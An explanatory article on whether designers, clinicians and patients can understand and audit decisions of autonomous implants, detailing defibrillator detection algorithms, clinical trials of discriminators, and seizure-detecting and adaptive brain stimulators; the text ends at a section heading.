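# Opaque algorithms in autonomous implants: can designers, clinicians and patients understand and audit what a device decides?

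## Autonomous implants and the ways their decisions can be opaque

An autonomous implant is a medical device inside the body that senses a biological signal and acts on it without asking a person each time. The most familiar example is the cardiac pacemaker, which doctors implant about a million times a year worldwide, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Providing Real-Time Guidance During Interventional Cardiology*. Other implants treat dangerous heart rhythms, epilepsy or Parkinson's disease, or let people with paralysis operate a computer. Autonomous implants act within seconds or less, often while the patient sleeps, so people usually have to find out afterwards why a device acted. A device is opaque to a person who cannot tell why it did what it did, or what it will do next, so the same device can be opaque to its wearer but not to its engineer.

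### Sensing, deciding and acting

Lu and Miao (2026), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, divide the work of a self-adjusting brain stimulator into sensing a signal, working out what state it indicates, and stimulating accordingly. A pacemaker follows the same cycle. A lead, which is an insulated wire with electrodes, carries the electrical signal of the heart's lower chamber to the implant. If a clinician sets the lowest permitted heart rate to 60 beats a minute, the longest permitted gap between beats is 60,000 ÷ 60 = 1,000 milliseconds. The implant restarts a timer at every beat, whether natural or paced. If the heart beats by itself after 800 milliseconds, the device withholds its pulse. If 1,000 milliseconds pass with no beat, it sends a pulse to make the heart contract. For a short time after each beat, the device also ignores what it senses, so that it does not mistake the end of one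 beat's electrical signal for another beat. In the emergency pacing mode of one family of pacemakers, this period lasts 250 milliseconds (Boston Scientific, *Reference Guide*).

The device "decides" by comparing a timer with a number. This is a closed loop because the pulse produces a heartbeat, which changes what the lead senses next. An open-loop device delivers the same stimulation until a clinician changes it. Schopp, Starke and Ienca note in *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (2026) that open-loop devices are still the more common kind for treating brain disorders.

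Four other devices follow the same cycle. An implanted defibrillator measures the time between heartbeats, [compares it with programmed limits](#), and can give a shock when the rhythm looks dangerously fast.

Responsive neurostimulation (RNS) uses an implant made by NeuroPace to send brief pulses into the brain when it detects activity linked to seizures. *Using vision transformers for electrographic seizure classification to aid physician review* describes the hardware, which has two leads with four electrodes each. Adaptive deep brain stimulation (adaptive DBS) automatically changes the strength of its stimulation in response to a brain signal and is mainly used for Parkinson's disease.

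A brain-computer interface acts outside the body. Its decoder is an algorithm that turns recorded brain activity into an intended movement, word or command, which drives a cursor or a machine. The user can watch the result and try again. China approved one such system, NEO, for sale in March 2026. NEO uses eight sensors on the membrane around the brain to control a pneumatic glove, as Dhawan explains in *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (2026). In the United States, Neuralink's implant is still investigational. The company had more than 30 participants when it announced in November 2026 that regulators had cleared its pivotal trial, as Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

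Many devices in use, including most pacemakers, defibrillators and seizure-triggered stimulators, run fixed rules that engineers wrote and in which clinicians adjust some of the numbers. *CLSP-REQA*, a proposal for a seizure predictor, describes the detectors in current implants as yes-or-no triggers based on fixed thresholds, with no indication of how reliable each trigger is. A fixed rule can still adapt a device's settings. For example, some Boston Scientific pacemakers test every 21 hours how strong a pulse the upper chamber needs, then set the output to twice that strength. Learned models, whose numbers come from fitting to data, are entering the field chiefly through decoders. In heart devices, researchers apply them mostly to diagnosis and remote monitoring, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* lists implants that reprogram themselves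 among the ideas still under exploration.

### Who controls what

The maker writes the firmware, the software in the implant that carries out its decisions. Clinicians cannot edit it, but they can change settings such as the lowest permitted heart rate. They do this with a programmer, an external computer in the clinic that reads the implant and sends it new values. Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007), which the company released for teaching, describes the usual division of labour: the factory loads standard settings, a physician replaces them at implantation, and nurses or technicians check the device at later visits under a physician's supervision.

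The maker also influences how clinicians program the device. Boston Scientific's programmer recommends settings for a given diagnosis and warns about or blocks conflicting combinations. Clinicians cannot change some settings at all, such as the 85-millisecond dead time after a sensed beat of the upper chamber in the company's defibrillators, according to *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*. They have more control over RNS, because physicians tune detection and stimulation by hand for several months after surgery. Patients control very little. The 2007 specification gives them only a magnet, which makes the pacemaker pace at a fixed rate while they hold it over the implant.

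The reason for a particular pulse or shock may therefore lie in the firmware, in a value that a clinician chose months earlier, or in a value that the device has since adjusted.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

A detector can miss an event it should treat, or treat one it should leave alone. In a hypothetical example, a defibrillator evaluates 1,000 episodes of fast heartbeat, of which 100 are dangerous.

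| | Device treats | Device does not treat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous rhythm | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless rhythm | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous episodes that the device treats, here 95 ÷ 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of harmless episodes that it leaves alone, 855 ÷ 900, also 95%. The 45 harmless episodes that it treats are false positives. They make up about a third of its 140 treatments, despite the high sensitivity and specificity, because harmless episodes are much more common than dangerous ones. Loosening the threshold usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

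Such figures also depend on someone identifying each episode correctly. *Seizure Detection Devices* reports that experts reviewing RNS recordings agreed only 79% of the time on whether a recording showed a seizure. Their kappa was 0.57, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Heart specialists also use "sensitivity" for a pacemaker setting, measured in millivolts, that determines how large a signal must be before the device counts it as a beat. *Temporary pacing following cardiac surgery* explains that a high value makes the device more likely to miss beats. A higher setting therefore means lower sensitivity in the statistical sense.

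### Four sources of opacity

A maker may treat its algorithm as property and keep it secret. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "shallow" opacity, since it comes from the maker's power to withhold the algorithm and not from the method of computation. Disclosure can also be partial. The 2007 pacemaker specification is public, but Boston Scientific disclaims its use for any product, so a reader learns how a pacemaker can work but not what code a particular implant runs. The specification is also vague in places. For example, it requires the device to recognise a fast rhythm in the upper chamber when the gaps between beats are "predominately, but not exclusively" shorter than a limit, without specifying how many short gaps are enough.

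A rule can be fully available and still too complex to follow. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, point out that a person cannot hold a model with millions of numbers in mind, so looking inside it does not help a doctor. Among decoders, *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* classes Kalman filters, which update a running estimate with each new measurement, as interpretable and deep neural networks as uninterpretable. Handwritten rules can also become hard to follow. The 2007 specification has 25 therapy settings across 18 pacing modes. Each is readable alone, but working out how they interact is laborious.

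A decision is also opaque when it leaves no record. The pacemaker in the specification keeps histograms, which are counts of paced and natural beats at each heart rate since the last reset. While a programmer is connected, the device can also label each event to the millisecond. If a patient faints at home, the histogram shows how often the device paced over the whole period, but not what it did in that minute. A stored trend of the pacing rate might help, if someone had switched it on and newer data had not yet overwritten the relevant part.

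Finally, people may know the rule but be unable to predict its effect in a living body. A dual-chamber pacemaker senses a beat in the upper chamber and then, if necessary, paces the lower one. In some patients, a pathway in the heart carries the paced beat back to the upper chamber. The device senses it as a new beat and paces again, and this loop can drive the heart too fast even though the device follows its rule at every step.

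A device can be clear in one of these respects and opaque in another. *Rapid atrial pacing above the maximum sensor rate* describes a 74-year-old man whose pacemaker had two programmed upper limits, 105 and 130 beats a minute. At a routine check, his clinicians found that it had paced the upper chamber of his heart at 180 to 190. They could read the settings, and the device had stored an electrogram, the heart's electrical signal as recorded by the implant's own leads. The behaviour still surprised them, and they had to reconstruct the device's timing cycles to explain it. The engineers of an experimental decoder may have all of its code and a log of every input and still be unable to follow how it reached an output. Different kinds of opacity need different remedies, since publishing the firmware would not recover a missing record and a better recorder would not make a large network understandable.

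### Who is asking, and for what

*IEEE P7001*, a draft engineering standard on transparency (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), starts from the observation that different people need different information about the same machine. For implants, four kinds of people matter most. Designers need to know whether the device does what it was meant to do in every situation and, if it doesn't, where the fault lies. Regulators need evidence that the device is safe enough to sell; under the draft standard, this starts with a technical specification and proof of testing and can extend to the source code. Clinicians want to know whether the device suits a particular patient and whether to change a setting. Patients want to know why the device shocked them and whether it will happen again while they are driving.

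Designers, clinicians and patients may need different explanations. Schopp, Starke and Ienca interviewed twenty clinicians for *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025). Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm, and eleven had concerns about what the system would do and whether patients would benefit. One insisted that engineers, at least, must understand how the system works. Twenty interviews in Germany and Switzerland are not enough to establish what clinicians in general want, but they are evidence against the assumption that everyone wants the same explanation.

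The word "understand" also covers several tasks. Explaining a shock means finding which measurement crossed which limit. Predicting the device's behaviour means being able to say, for instance, whether it would shock the same patient during a hard run. Auditing means checking a stored record against the rule and settings in force at the time, preferably by someone who does not have to rely on the maker's account. Success at one does not guarantee the others. An experienced clinician may predict a device well without knowing its algorithm, and investigators may fully explain a past shock without knowing when the heart will next produce such a signal. Of the three, auditing depends most on design choices made years earlier, and Winfield and colleagues consider an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder essential in autonomous systems.

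### Two kinds of opacity in learned models

For learned models, there is a further distinction between inference opacity and training opacity. A learned model computes *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) = *y*, where *x* is the recorded signal, *y* is the output and *w* is the list of weights, the numbers fixed by training. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why the model gives output *y* for input *x*. Training opacity means that they cannot say how the training data led to these weights. Hatherley and colleagues take both definitions from the researcher Anders Søgaard.

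The training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on the training examples, is well understood. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), students in a first course often program it themselves. But Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how it unfolds, because small differences in the starting weights can grow, each adjustment depends on the results of earlier ones, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data. These properties are part of how neural networks learn, so some of this opacity may be impossible to remove.

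The two kinds of opacity can occur separately. If the training data for a short decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions about a signal) has been lost, anyone can still follow how the tree reaches an output, but nobody can say why its cut-off is 14 and not 12. Inference opacity is the more pressing problem for a clinician facing a strange output, while training opacity matters more to an engineer who wants to know which recordings caused a fault and whether retraining will fix it. After retraining, users may be unable to tell why the new version treats a signal differently from the old one. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this update opacity and classes it as a form of inference opacity.

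## How an implanted defibrillator decides to give a shock

Makers publish much of the logic behind an implanted defibrillator's fixed rules, so the device is a good test of how much people can learn from a readable rule. It must distinguish dangerous fast heart rhythms from harmless ones. Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles. It can kill, and it can turn into ventricular fibrillation (VF), in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping blood. Other fast rhythms start higher in the heart, including the normal response to exercise and atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, the atria. These rarely kill, and when the device treats one of them, cardiologists call the treatment "inappropriate".

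### From signal to heart rate

The device first turns a continuous electrical signal into a list of beats. Abbas, Jang and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, describe a typical method. The device counts a beat when the signal crosses a threshold, measures the height of the peak, and then ignores the signal for a short "blanking" period. The threshold then restarts at three quarters of that height and falls towards a minimum until the next beat. The falling threshold helps the device detect the small signals of fibrillation without counting the tail of a large normal beat. In one family of Boston Scientific defibrillators, the device ignores the ventricle for 135 milliseconds after each beat it senses there, and ignores every chamber for 500 milliseconds after a shock. Clinicians cannot change either period.

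Mistakes at this stage affect all the later tests. If the device counts the recovery wave after each heartbeat as another beat, it measures a heart rate of 100 beats per minute as 200.

The device then measures the interval between successive ventricular beats and compares it with the limits of one to three rate zones. In the standard two-zone setting on these Boston Scientific models, the VT zone begins at 160 beats a minute (an interval of 375 milliseconds) and the VF zone at 200 (300 milliseconds).

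The device treats only if short intervals persist. For each zone, it checks the ten most recent intervals and starts a timer when eight of them are short enough. The timer resets to zero if fewer than six of the latest ten qualify. When the time is up, the most recent interval must also fall in the zone.

Medtronic's devices count beats instead of seconds. *EVERA MRI S DR SURESCAN DDMC3D4*, a specification sheet for one model, lists settings for the VF zone that range from 12 short intervals out of 16 to 120 out of 160. If the heart beats steadily every 300 milliseconds, the device waits between 3.6 and 36 seconds, depending on the setting.

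Defibrillators from different manufacturers can wait different lengths of time before treating the same rhythm, even when they are programmed according to expert advice. *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement on optimal implantable* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2019) recommends settings for each manufacturer. With the settings for patients with no history of VT, a steady rhythm with 280 milliseconds between beats (214 beats a minute) would have to last about 8 seconds before a Medtronic device treated it. On a Boston Scientific device, it would have to last about 5 or 14 seconds, depending on which of two recommended options the clinician chose.

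### The discriminators

If a rhythm lasts long enough in the VT zone, the device can apply discriminators before it treats. They use four kinds of evidence.

One test is for sudden onset. VT usually begins abruptly, while exercise speeds the heart up gradually. The test does little to distinguish VT from atrial fibrillation, which can also begin abruptly.

Regularity helps there, because VT is usually regular and atrial fibrillation usually is not. Abbas and colleagues model the regularity test as the variance of the intervals, (1/*n*)[Σ*x*² − (Σ*x*)²/*n*], where *x* is each interval and *n* is the number of intervals. A variance above a set limit suggests atrial fibrillation.

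A device with a lead in the atrium can also compare the atrial and ventricular rates. If the ventricles beat faster than the atria, the rhythm almost certainly starts in the ventricles. Equal rates are harder to interpret, because a beat that starts in the ventricles can travel backwards and set off the atria. A clinician writing for HMP Global Learning Network estimated from experience that about 15% of cases with equal rates at 180 beats a minute are VT.

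The last kind of evidence is the shape of the beat on the electrogram. A beat that starts in the ventricles spreads through the heart by a different route, so it usually looks different from a normal one. The device stores a template of the patient's normal beat for comparison. In Boston Scientific's version, as Abbas and colleagues describe it, the device samples eight points *s*<sub>i</sub> on the current beat and compares them with the matching points *m*<sub>i</sub> on the template:

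ρ = (8Σ*s*<sub>i</sub>*m*<sub>i</sub> − Σ*s*<sub>i</sub>Σ*m*<sub>i</sub>)² ÷ [(8Σ*s*<sub>i</sub>² − (Σ*s*<sub>i</sub>)²)(8Σ*m*<sub>i</sub>² − (Σ*m*<sub>i</sub>)²)]

The score is 1 if the two shapes are the same, even if one beat is taller, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If three of the last ten beats score above a threshold, the device treats the rhythm as harmless.

No single test reliably separates the two groups, so how a maker combines the tests matters a great deal. Boston Scientific offers two combinations, Onset/Stability and Rhythm ID. Onset/Stability relies mainly on the timing of beats. Rhythm ID starts treatment at once if the ventricles are beating faster than the atria. Otherwise, it withholds treatment if the beat shape matches the template, or if the rhythm is irregular and the atria are fast. In all other cases, it treats.

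Medtronic's PR Logic relies on the pattern and timing of atrial and ventricular beats. Medtronic engineers Brown, Christensen and Gillberg explain in *Improved Discrimination of VT from SVT in Dual-Chamber ICDs by Combined Analysis* (2002) that, to err on the side of safety, PR Logic classes ambiguous patterns as dangerous.

### Pacing or shock

In the VT zone, treatment usually starts with antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of pulses slightly faster than the abnormal rhythm, which can stop that rhythm without a shock. If pacing fails, the device delivers shocks. In the VF zone, it moves to a shock almost immediately, although some models try one burst of pacing first. The device needs time to charge, and before delivering the shock it checks again that the fast rhythm is still present, unless the clinician has programmed it to deliver the shock regardless.

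After a shock, Boston Scientific's devices no longer use onset or beat shape for the rest of the episode, and in the VF zone they wait only one second before treating again. Explaining why a patient received three shocks in a row may therefore require one set of rules for the first shock and another for the next two.

### One episode under two settings

Suppose a patient's heart is beating every 700 milliseconds when atrial fibrillation begins. The next ten ventricular intervals, in milliseconds, are 310, 322, 305, 390, 315, 328, 308, 345, 318 and 325, an average rate of 184 beats a minute. The device uses the standard two zones, waits 2.5 seconds in the VT zone and one second in the VF zone, and has Rhythm ID switched on. The regularity limit in this example is a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds.

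| Test | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VF zone, under 300 ms | 0 of 10 intervals | Timer does not start |
| VT zone, under 375 ms | 9 of 10 intervals | Timer starts |
| Sudden onset | 700 to 310 ms, a drop of 56% | Suggests VT |
| Regularity | Standard deviation of 24 ms | Suggests atrial fibrillation |
| Atrial and ventricular rates | 400 and 184 beats a minute | Ventricles are not faster |
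| Beat shape | 8 of 10 beats match the template | Suggests a harmless rhythm |

If the same pattern continues for 2.5 seconds, the device applies the discriminators. Rhythm ID detects that the ventricles are not faster than the atria and that the beats match the template, so it withholds treatment. It does not use onset. A device that relied on onset alone would have treated the patient because the rhythm began suddenly.

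Now suppose the clinician had lowered the start of the VF zone from 200 to 180 beats a minute, perhaps to treat a patient prone to VT at about that rate sooner. The limit becomes 333 milliseconds, and eight of the ten intervals are shorter than that. The VF timer starts and runs out after one second. Discriminators do not operate in the VF zone, so the device treats the atrial fibrillation as VF and prepares a shock. Boston Scientific's manual clearly warns of this, but a clinician who looked only at the list of active discriminators would see Rhythm ID switched on and might expect it to prevent the shock.

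### Needless shocks and missed rhythms

Higher rate limits, longer waits and stricter discriminators all reduce needless treatment, but each can also delay or prevent treatment a patient needs. If the only treatment zone begins at 200 beats a minute, for example, the device will never treat VT at 185. A missed rhythm can be fatal. Needless shocks are painful and frightening, as the lawyer Karen Sandler found when her defibrillator shocked her during pregnancy.

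Clinicians can see the harm from withholding shocks more easily than the benefit. Stiles and colleagues point out that the device records a missed lethal rhythm in detail, while patients who avoid an unnecessary shock never know it. They revised their recommended settings after reports of patients who came to harm under the earlier ones, but argued that randomised trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases.

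The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested how much changing the settings alone could reduce inappropriate treatment. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients, who had defibrillators as a precaution, to one of three programmes and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012), conventional programming treated rhythms of 170 to 199 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds. A "high-rate" programme treated only rhythms of at least 200, and a "delayed" programme waited 60 seconds before treating rhythms of 170 to 199. Inappropriate treatment, which includes pacing as well as shocks, occurred in 4% of patients in the high-rate group and 6% in the delayed group. Citeline's *American Heart Association In Brief* reported that better programming reduced the risk of inappropriate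 treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55%.

The trial also suggested that many correct treatments had been unnecessary. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), 22% of patients in the conventional group received appropriate treatment, against 6% in the delayed group. Almost all of the difference was in pacing. Appropriate shocks were about equally common in both groups, the same share of patients fainted, and deaths were somewhat lower with the delay (4.3% against 6.6%, which could still be due to chance). Because patients were assigned to the groups at random, the most likely explanation is that many of these rhythms stopped by themselves within the minute. "Appropriate" therefore means only that the device identified the rhythm correctly, not that the patient needed treatment.

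Published rates of inappropriate treatment vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Abbas and colleagues cite rates of 46% to 62% of treated episodes, depending on the device and its settings. The 4% and 6% in MADIT-RIT are shares of patients, so they are not directly comparable. One patient with many needless treatments can considerably raise the share of treated episodes that are inappropriate. The MADIT-RIT figures are also more than a decade old and come from people without known VT, so they are a poor guide to the risk for someone who has already had it.

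### What the manuals leave out

Manufacturers disclose a great deal in their manuals. Boston Scientific's manual gives the zone limits, the eight-of-ten rule, the fixed blanking periods, the order of the tests in Rhythm ID and the situations in which they do not apply. MicroPort, another maker, describes its own discrimination method in a 40-page document, *PARAD/PARAD+* (2018). Outsiders have used such material to rebuild the algorithms. Yang, Gu and Jiang (2021), in *Model-based Pre-clinical Trials for Medical Devices Using Statistical Model Checking*, worked with versions of Rhythm ID and PR Logic that researchers had inferred from published descriptions. Lydon, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *SimICD*, wrote a virtual defibrillator from Boston Scientific's manuals.

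The reconstructions differ on when the device withholds treatment. In the 2015 version by Abbas and colleagues, three matching beats out of ten are enough, while the pseudocode that Lydon and colleagues published requires more than three. A patient with exactly three matching beats would get no treatment under the first version and a burst of pacing under the second. At most one version can match the firmware, and a reader of the two papers cannot tell which.

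Published formulas can have gaps too. The correlation formula above squares its numerator, which removes the sign, so an upside-down copy of the template would also score 1. The formula does not show whether the real device guards against this. Brown and colleagues define the score in Medtronic's shape test, called Wavelet, as the size of the difference between two beats divided by the size of the template. By that definition, identical beats would score 0%, but normal beats in the paper's examples score between 71% and 84%. The device presumably subtracts the ratio from one, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the definition.

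Some makers limit what they disclose. MicroPort's *Tachyarrhythmia Suspicion and Detection* carries a notice that it omits details and particular cases, and refers readers to a sales representative. Evidence of performance can also be limited. Boston Scientific states that no clinical data favour either of its discriminator packages for any given type of patient, and advises clinicians to assess the settings individually.

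### The RIGHT trial

The Rhythm ID Going Head to Head Trial (RIGHT) compared discrimination algorithms from two manufacturers, Guidant and Medtronic. Guidant, which Boston Scientific bought in 2006, developed Rhythm ID. The manual for the Guidant device in the trial, the *Vitality 2 Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator System Guide*, already had a section on the algorithm. Boston Scientific sponsored the trial. According to Yang and colleagues, the trial's planners assumed that patients with Rhythm ID would have a 25% lower risk of inappropriate treatment than patients with Medtronic's devices.

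*The Rhythm ID Going Head to Head Trial (RIGHT)* (Berger, Lerew and colleagues, 2006) describes a plan to enrol about 2,000 patients at about 100 hospitals and randomly assign each to a Guidant or a Medtronic defibrillator. The trial would randomise patients separately at each centre, and separately for single-chamber devices, which sense only the ventricle, and dual-chamber devices, which also sense the atrium. The Medtronic devices used PR Logic or Wavelet. The main outcome was the time to a patient's first inappropriate treatment, whether pacing or shock, and an independent committee would judge the recorded episodes. In both groups, clinicians programmed two zones and switched on discriminators for rates between 150 and 200 beats a minute.

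The trial enrolled 1,962 patients and followed them for an average of 18 months.

| | Guidant | Medtronic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 985 | 977 |
| Single-chamber / dual-chamber | 507 / 478 | 503 / 474 |
| Patients with inappropriate treatment | 246 (25%) | 187 (19%) |

The planners had expected a hazard ratio of about 0.75, meaning the risk over time in the Guidant group divided by that in the Medtronic group. The observed ratio was 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.62), so patients with Rhythm ID had a 34% higher risk. For inappropriate shocks alone, the ratio was 1.63. Deaths did not differ between the groups, and most of the difference in treatment arose at heart rates below 175 beats a minute.

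The difference appeared only in single-chamber devices. Without an atrial lead, Rhythm ID cannot compare the atrial and ventricular rates, and in Boston Scientific's later manual the first decision in such a device depends on beat shape alone. Medtronic's Wavelet also compares beats with a stored template. The trial therefore found a difference in the devices where plain descriptions of the two rules would sound most alike, since both withhold treatment if the beat looks normal.

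RIGHT is limited as evidence about algorithms because it compared whole devices, including their sensing circuits, and clinicians knew which device each patient had. Yang and colleagues add that the committee worked from short recordings and discarded an episode if no two of its three physicians agreed. The 25% was also a planning assumption, and there was a practical reason to be optimistic, since assuming half the difference would have required four times as many patients. Even so, the sponsor had access to Rhythm ID's code and is unlikely to have paid for the trial if it had expected to lose. Yang and colleagues later found a difference in the same direction in simulation, but only for dual-chamber devices, where RIGHT had found no difference.

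Someone who can read the device's rule can predict what it will do with a given series of beats, but to predict how often it will be wrong, they also need to know which rhythms patients will have and how accurately the device will sense them. Brown and colleagues give figures from an earlier Medtronic trial in which PR Logic classed 457 of 1,368 harmless episodes as dangerous. Faulty sensing or the programmed settings caused 205 of these errors, which no one could have predicted from the discrimination rule alone. Of the other 252, 174 came from one pattern, in which each atrial beat led to a ventricular beat after an unusually long delay. An engineer could have found that weakness by reading the rule, but would have needed patient data to learn how common it was.

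Researchers can also use recorded episodes to test whether a new rule is better. Brown and colleagues replayed 39 harmless episodes that PR Logic had misclassified in patients. With the settings used in the replay, PR Logic still misclassified 33, and a version that also checked beat shape misclassified 7. Both versions detected all 208 dangerous episodes. The sample was small and included only episodes that the original device had classed as dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the new rule would fail in ordinary use.

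## How brain stimulators decide when and how strongly to stimulate

The rules inside brain stimulators are mostly shorter than those in a defibrillator. RNS compares a few seconds of brain activity with the minute or two before, and adaptive DBS compares one number with one or two thresholds. But it is harder to tell whether these devices have acted correctly. Cardiologists can often look at a stored episode and name the rhythm, whereas nobody may know whether the brain activity that set off a pulse would have become a seizure, or how much stimulation a person with Parkinson's disease needed at that minute.

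### Three detectors for seizure-related activity

RNS samples the electrocorticogram, the electrical activity that its leads pick up directly from the brain, 250 times a second. *Closed-loop Neurostimulation* (Sun and Morrell, 2014) describes the device's three detection tools. Sun and Morrell both worked for NeuroPace, which makes RNS and chose methods simple enough for an implant with little power and a small processor.

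The bandpass tool detects waves within a chosen range of frequency and amplitude. It cuts the signal at every peak and trough into "half-waves". The height of a half-wave gives the amplitude and its length gives the frequency, so a half-wave of 50 milliseconds belongs to a wave of 10 cycles a second. The physician sets a minimum and maximum frequency, a minimum amplitude and a minimum duration. *Effects of anterior thalamic nuclei stimulation on hippocampal activity* describes a patient for whom one detector covered 17 to 125 cycles a second with the amplitude set at 4%, and another covered 2 to 125 with the amplitude set at 32%. Both had a duration setting of about half a second.

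The line-length tool measures how far the signal travels up and down. For samples *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, the line length is the sum of the absolute differences between successive samples:

*L* = |*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>| + |*x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*x*<sub>n</sub> − *x*<sub>n−1</sub>|

RNS divides this sum by the number of differences, which lets it compare a short window with a long one. A hypothetical example with five samples in each window shows the arithmetic.

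| Window | Samples (microvolts) | Differences | Line length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 10, 14, 11, 15, 10 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 16 | 4 |
| Latest | 10, 18, 11, 19, 12 | 8, 7, 8, 7 | 30 | 7.5 |

The average has risen by 3.5 ÷ 4, or 87.5%. The device would detect an event with the threshold at 75% but not at 100%. Line length increases when waves get taller or faster. A signal that climbed steadily from 10 to 19 would cover the same range as the latest window, but its line length would be only 9.

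The short window usually lasts one to four seconds and the long one a minute or two, according to NeuroPace's *RNS System Programming Manual* (2026), which now calls this detector "Power Change". Because the threshold is relative, a burst that counts as an event after two quiet minutes may not count after two busy ones. The manual calls the percentage "sensitivity", but a higher number makes the device less sensitive, as with the pacemaker setting of that name.

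The area tool compares a short window with a long one in the same way, but it measures the area between the signal and the zero line. It therefore responds to the size of the waves regardless of their frequency. Physicians seldom use it, and the programming software never suggests it.

### From detection to stimulation

A physician can define up to four patterns for the device to detect, two on each of two recording channels. The device starts with a standard detector, usually a 75% power change on one channel of each lead, mainly to collect examples. At a later visit, the physician opens a stored recording and touches the point where detection should begin. The software selects the next three seconds, proposes a detector fitted to them, and shows where that detector would have fired on all of the patient's stored recordings. The physician can therefore check a setting before using it, at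 least against activity the device has stored.

When the device detects a pattern, it delivers the first of up to five therapies. Each therapy consists of one or two bursts of pulses. With NeuroPace's recommended starting settings, a burst lasts 100 milliseconds at 200 pulses a second. The device then senses again. If the activity is still there, it delivers the second therapy, and so on up to the fifth. If the activity has gone, the episode ends, and the next episode starts from the first therapy. Physicians can choose a different first therapy for each of two groups of patterns, but the later therapies are the same whichever pattern the device detects.

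The device rarely gets far down this list. Sisterson, Wozny and colleagues (2020), in *A Rational Approach to Understanding and Evaluating Responsive Neurostimulation*, followed 12 patients and found an average of 1.1 stimulations per episode, so the detected activity had usually stopped after one therapy. The therapy may not have been the cause, since much of the activity might have ended anyway, like many of the fast heart rhythms in MADIT-RIT.

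Physicians also set a daily limit on treatment. NeuroPace's manual defines it as the number of episodes the device will treat in a day, while Sisterson and colleagues describe it as a number of therapies. At 1.1 stimulations per episode, the two definitions give similar results. The limit in their patients was typically 2,000, and the devices reached it on 5.6% of treatment days on average, with a maximum of 28%. Once the device reaches the limit, it stops treating until the count resets at an hour the physician has chosen. The same brain activity could therefore trigger stimulation in the morning but not in the evening.

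### Why most detections are not seizures

Limits in the thousands make sense only because RNS stimulates so often. Sun and Morrell report that most patients received stimulation 600 to 2,000 times a day, for a total of less than five minutes. Sisterson and colleagues' patients had about 40 detected events an hour, or roughly 950 a day. Those who answered a survey reported an average of about 60 seizures a month, or two a day, before the operation.

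Physicians intentionally set the detectors to pick up spikes and rhythms that sometimes develop into a seizure, because the aim is to stimulate before the seizure develops. Most of this activity never becomes a seizure. NeuroPace's manual warns that settings which detect activity early usually also produce numerous detections, and calls this "expected and acceptable behavior". Longer detections are more likely to be seizures. In the patient with the two bandpass detectors, more than 90% of detections that lasted over 30 seconds were seizures on the recording, but that figure will not hold for every patient. *Expert and deep learning model identification of iEEG seizures* reports that many, but not all, recordings of such long episodes contain a seizure.

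Sun and Morrell conclude that the terms "false positive" and "false negative" do not apply to RNS, because nobody can know which detections would have led to a seizure. This is a fair description of an effective treatment. In the main trial, seizures fell by 38% in patients who received stimulation and by 17% in patients whose implanted device was not stimulating. But it also means that a physician cannot check the detector in the usual way, by counting its errors as a cardiologist counts inappropriate shocks. The physician has to wait to see whether the patient's seizures become less frequent, and NeuroPace recommends visits about every three months for this purpose. *Invasive neurophysiology and whole brain connectomics for neural decoding* describes the search for good settings as largely manual work that can take months or years and may never succeed.

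The results of this tuning differ greatly between patients. In a study by Sisterson and colleagues, some patients had received more than ten times as much electrical charge as others eight and a half months after implantation. In three of the 71 periods between changes of settings, stimulation came on average up to a second before the seizure-like activity began. The researchers suggest that unneeded stimulation may sometimes have set off the activity. Three periods are too few to show whether this happened, but the possibility is hard to rule out in a closed loop because the recording after each pulse includes the pulse's effect.

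### Beta power as a measure of symptoms

RNS mainly decides when to stimulate, while an adaptive DBS device for Parkinson's disease stimulates all the time and decides how strongly. Surgeons usually place its leads in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. In people with the disease, the nerve cells there tend to be active together in a rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles a second, a range known as the beta band. Beta power is the strength of that rhythm. Medtronic's Percept device measures it by splitting the signal into frequencies and adding up the power in a band 5 cycles a second wide, centred on the patient's own peak frequency.

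Beta power tends to be high when a patient is slow and stiff, and both medication and stimulation lower it. The devices therefore stimulate more when beta power is high and less when it is low. Too little stimulation lets symptoms return, while too much, especially on top of medication, can cause involuntary movements called dyskinesia.

Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, note that beta activity, the signal that guides stimulation, accounts for only 17% to 20% of the differences in symptom severity between patients and does not track tremor. They add that the device relies on changes within one patient, which beta power may follow more closely.

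### Three rules for setting the current

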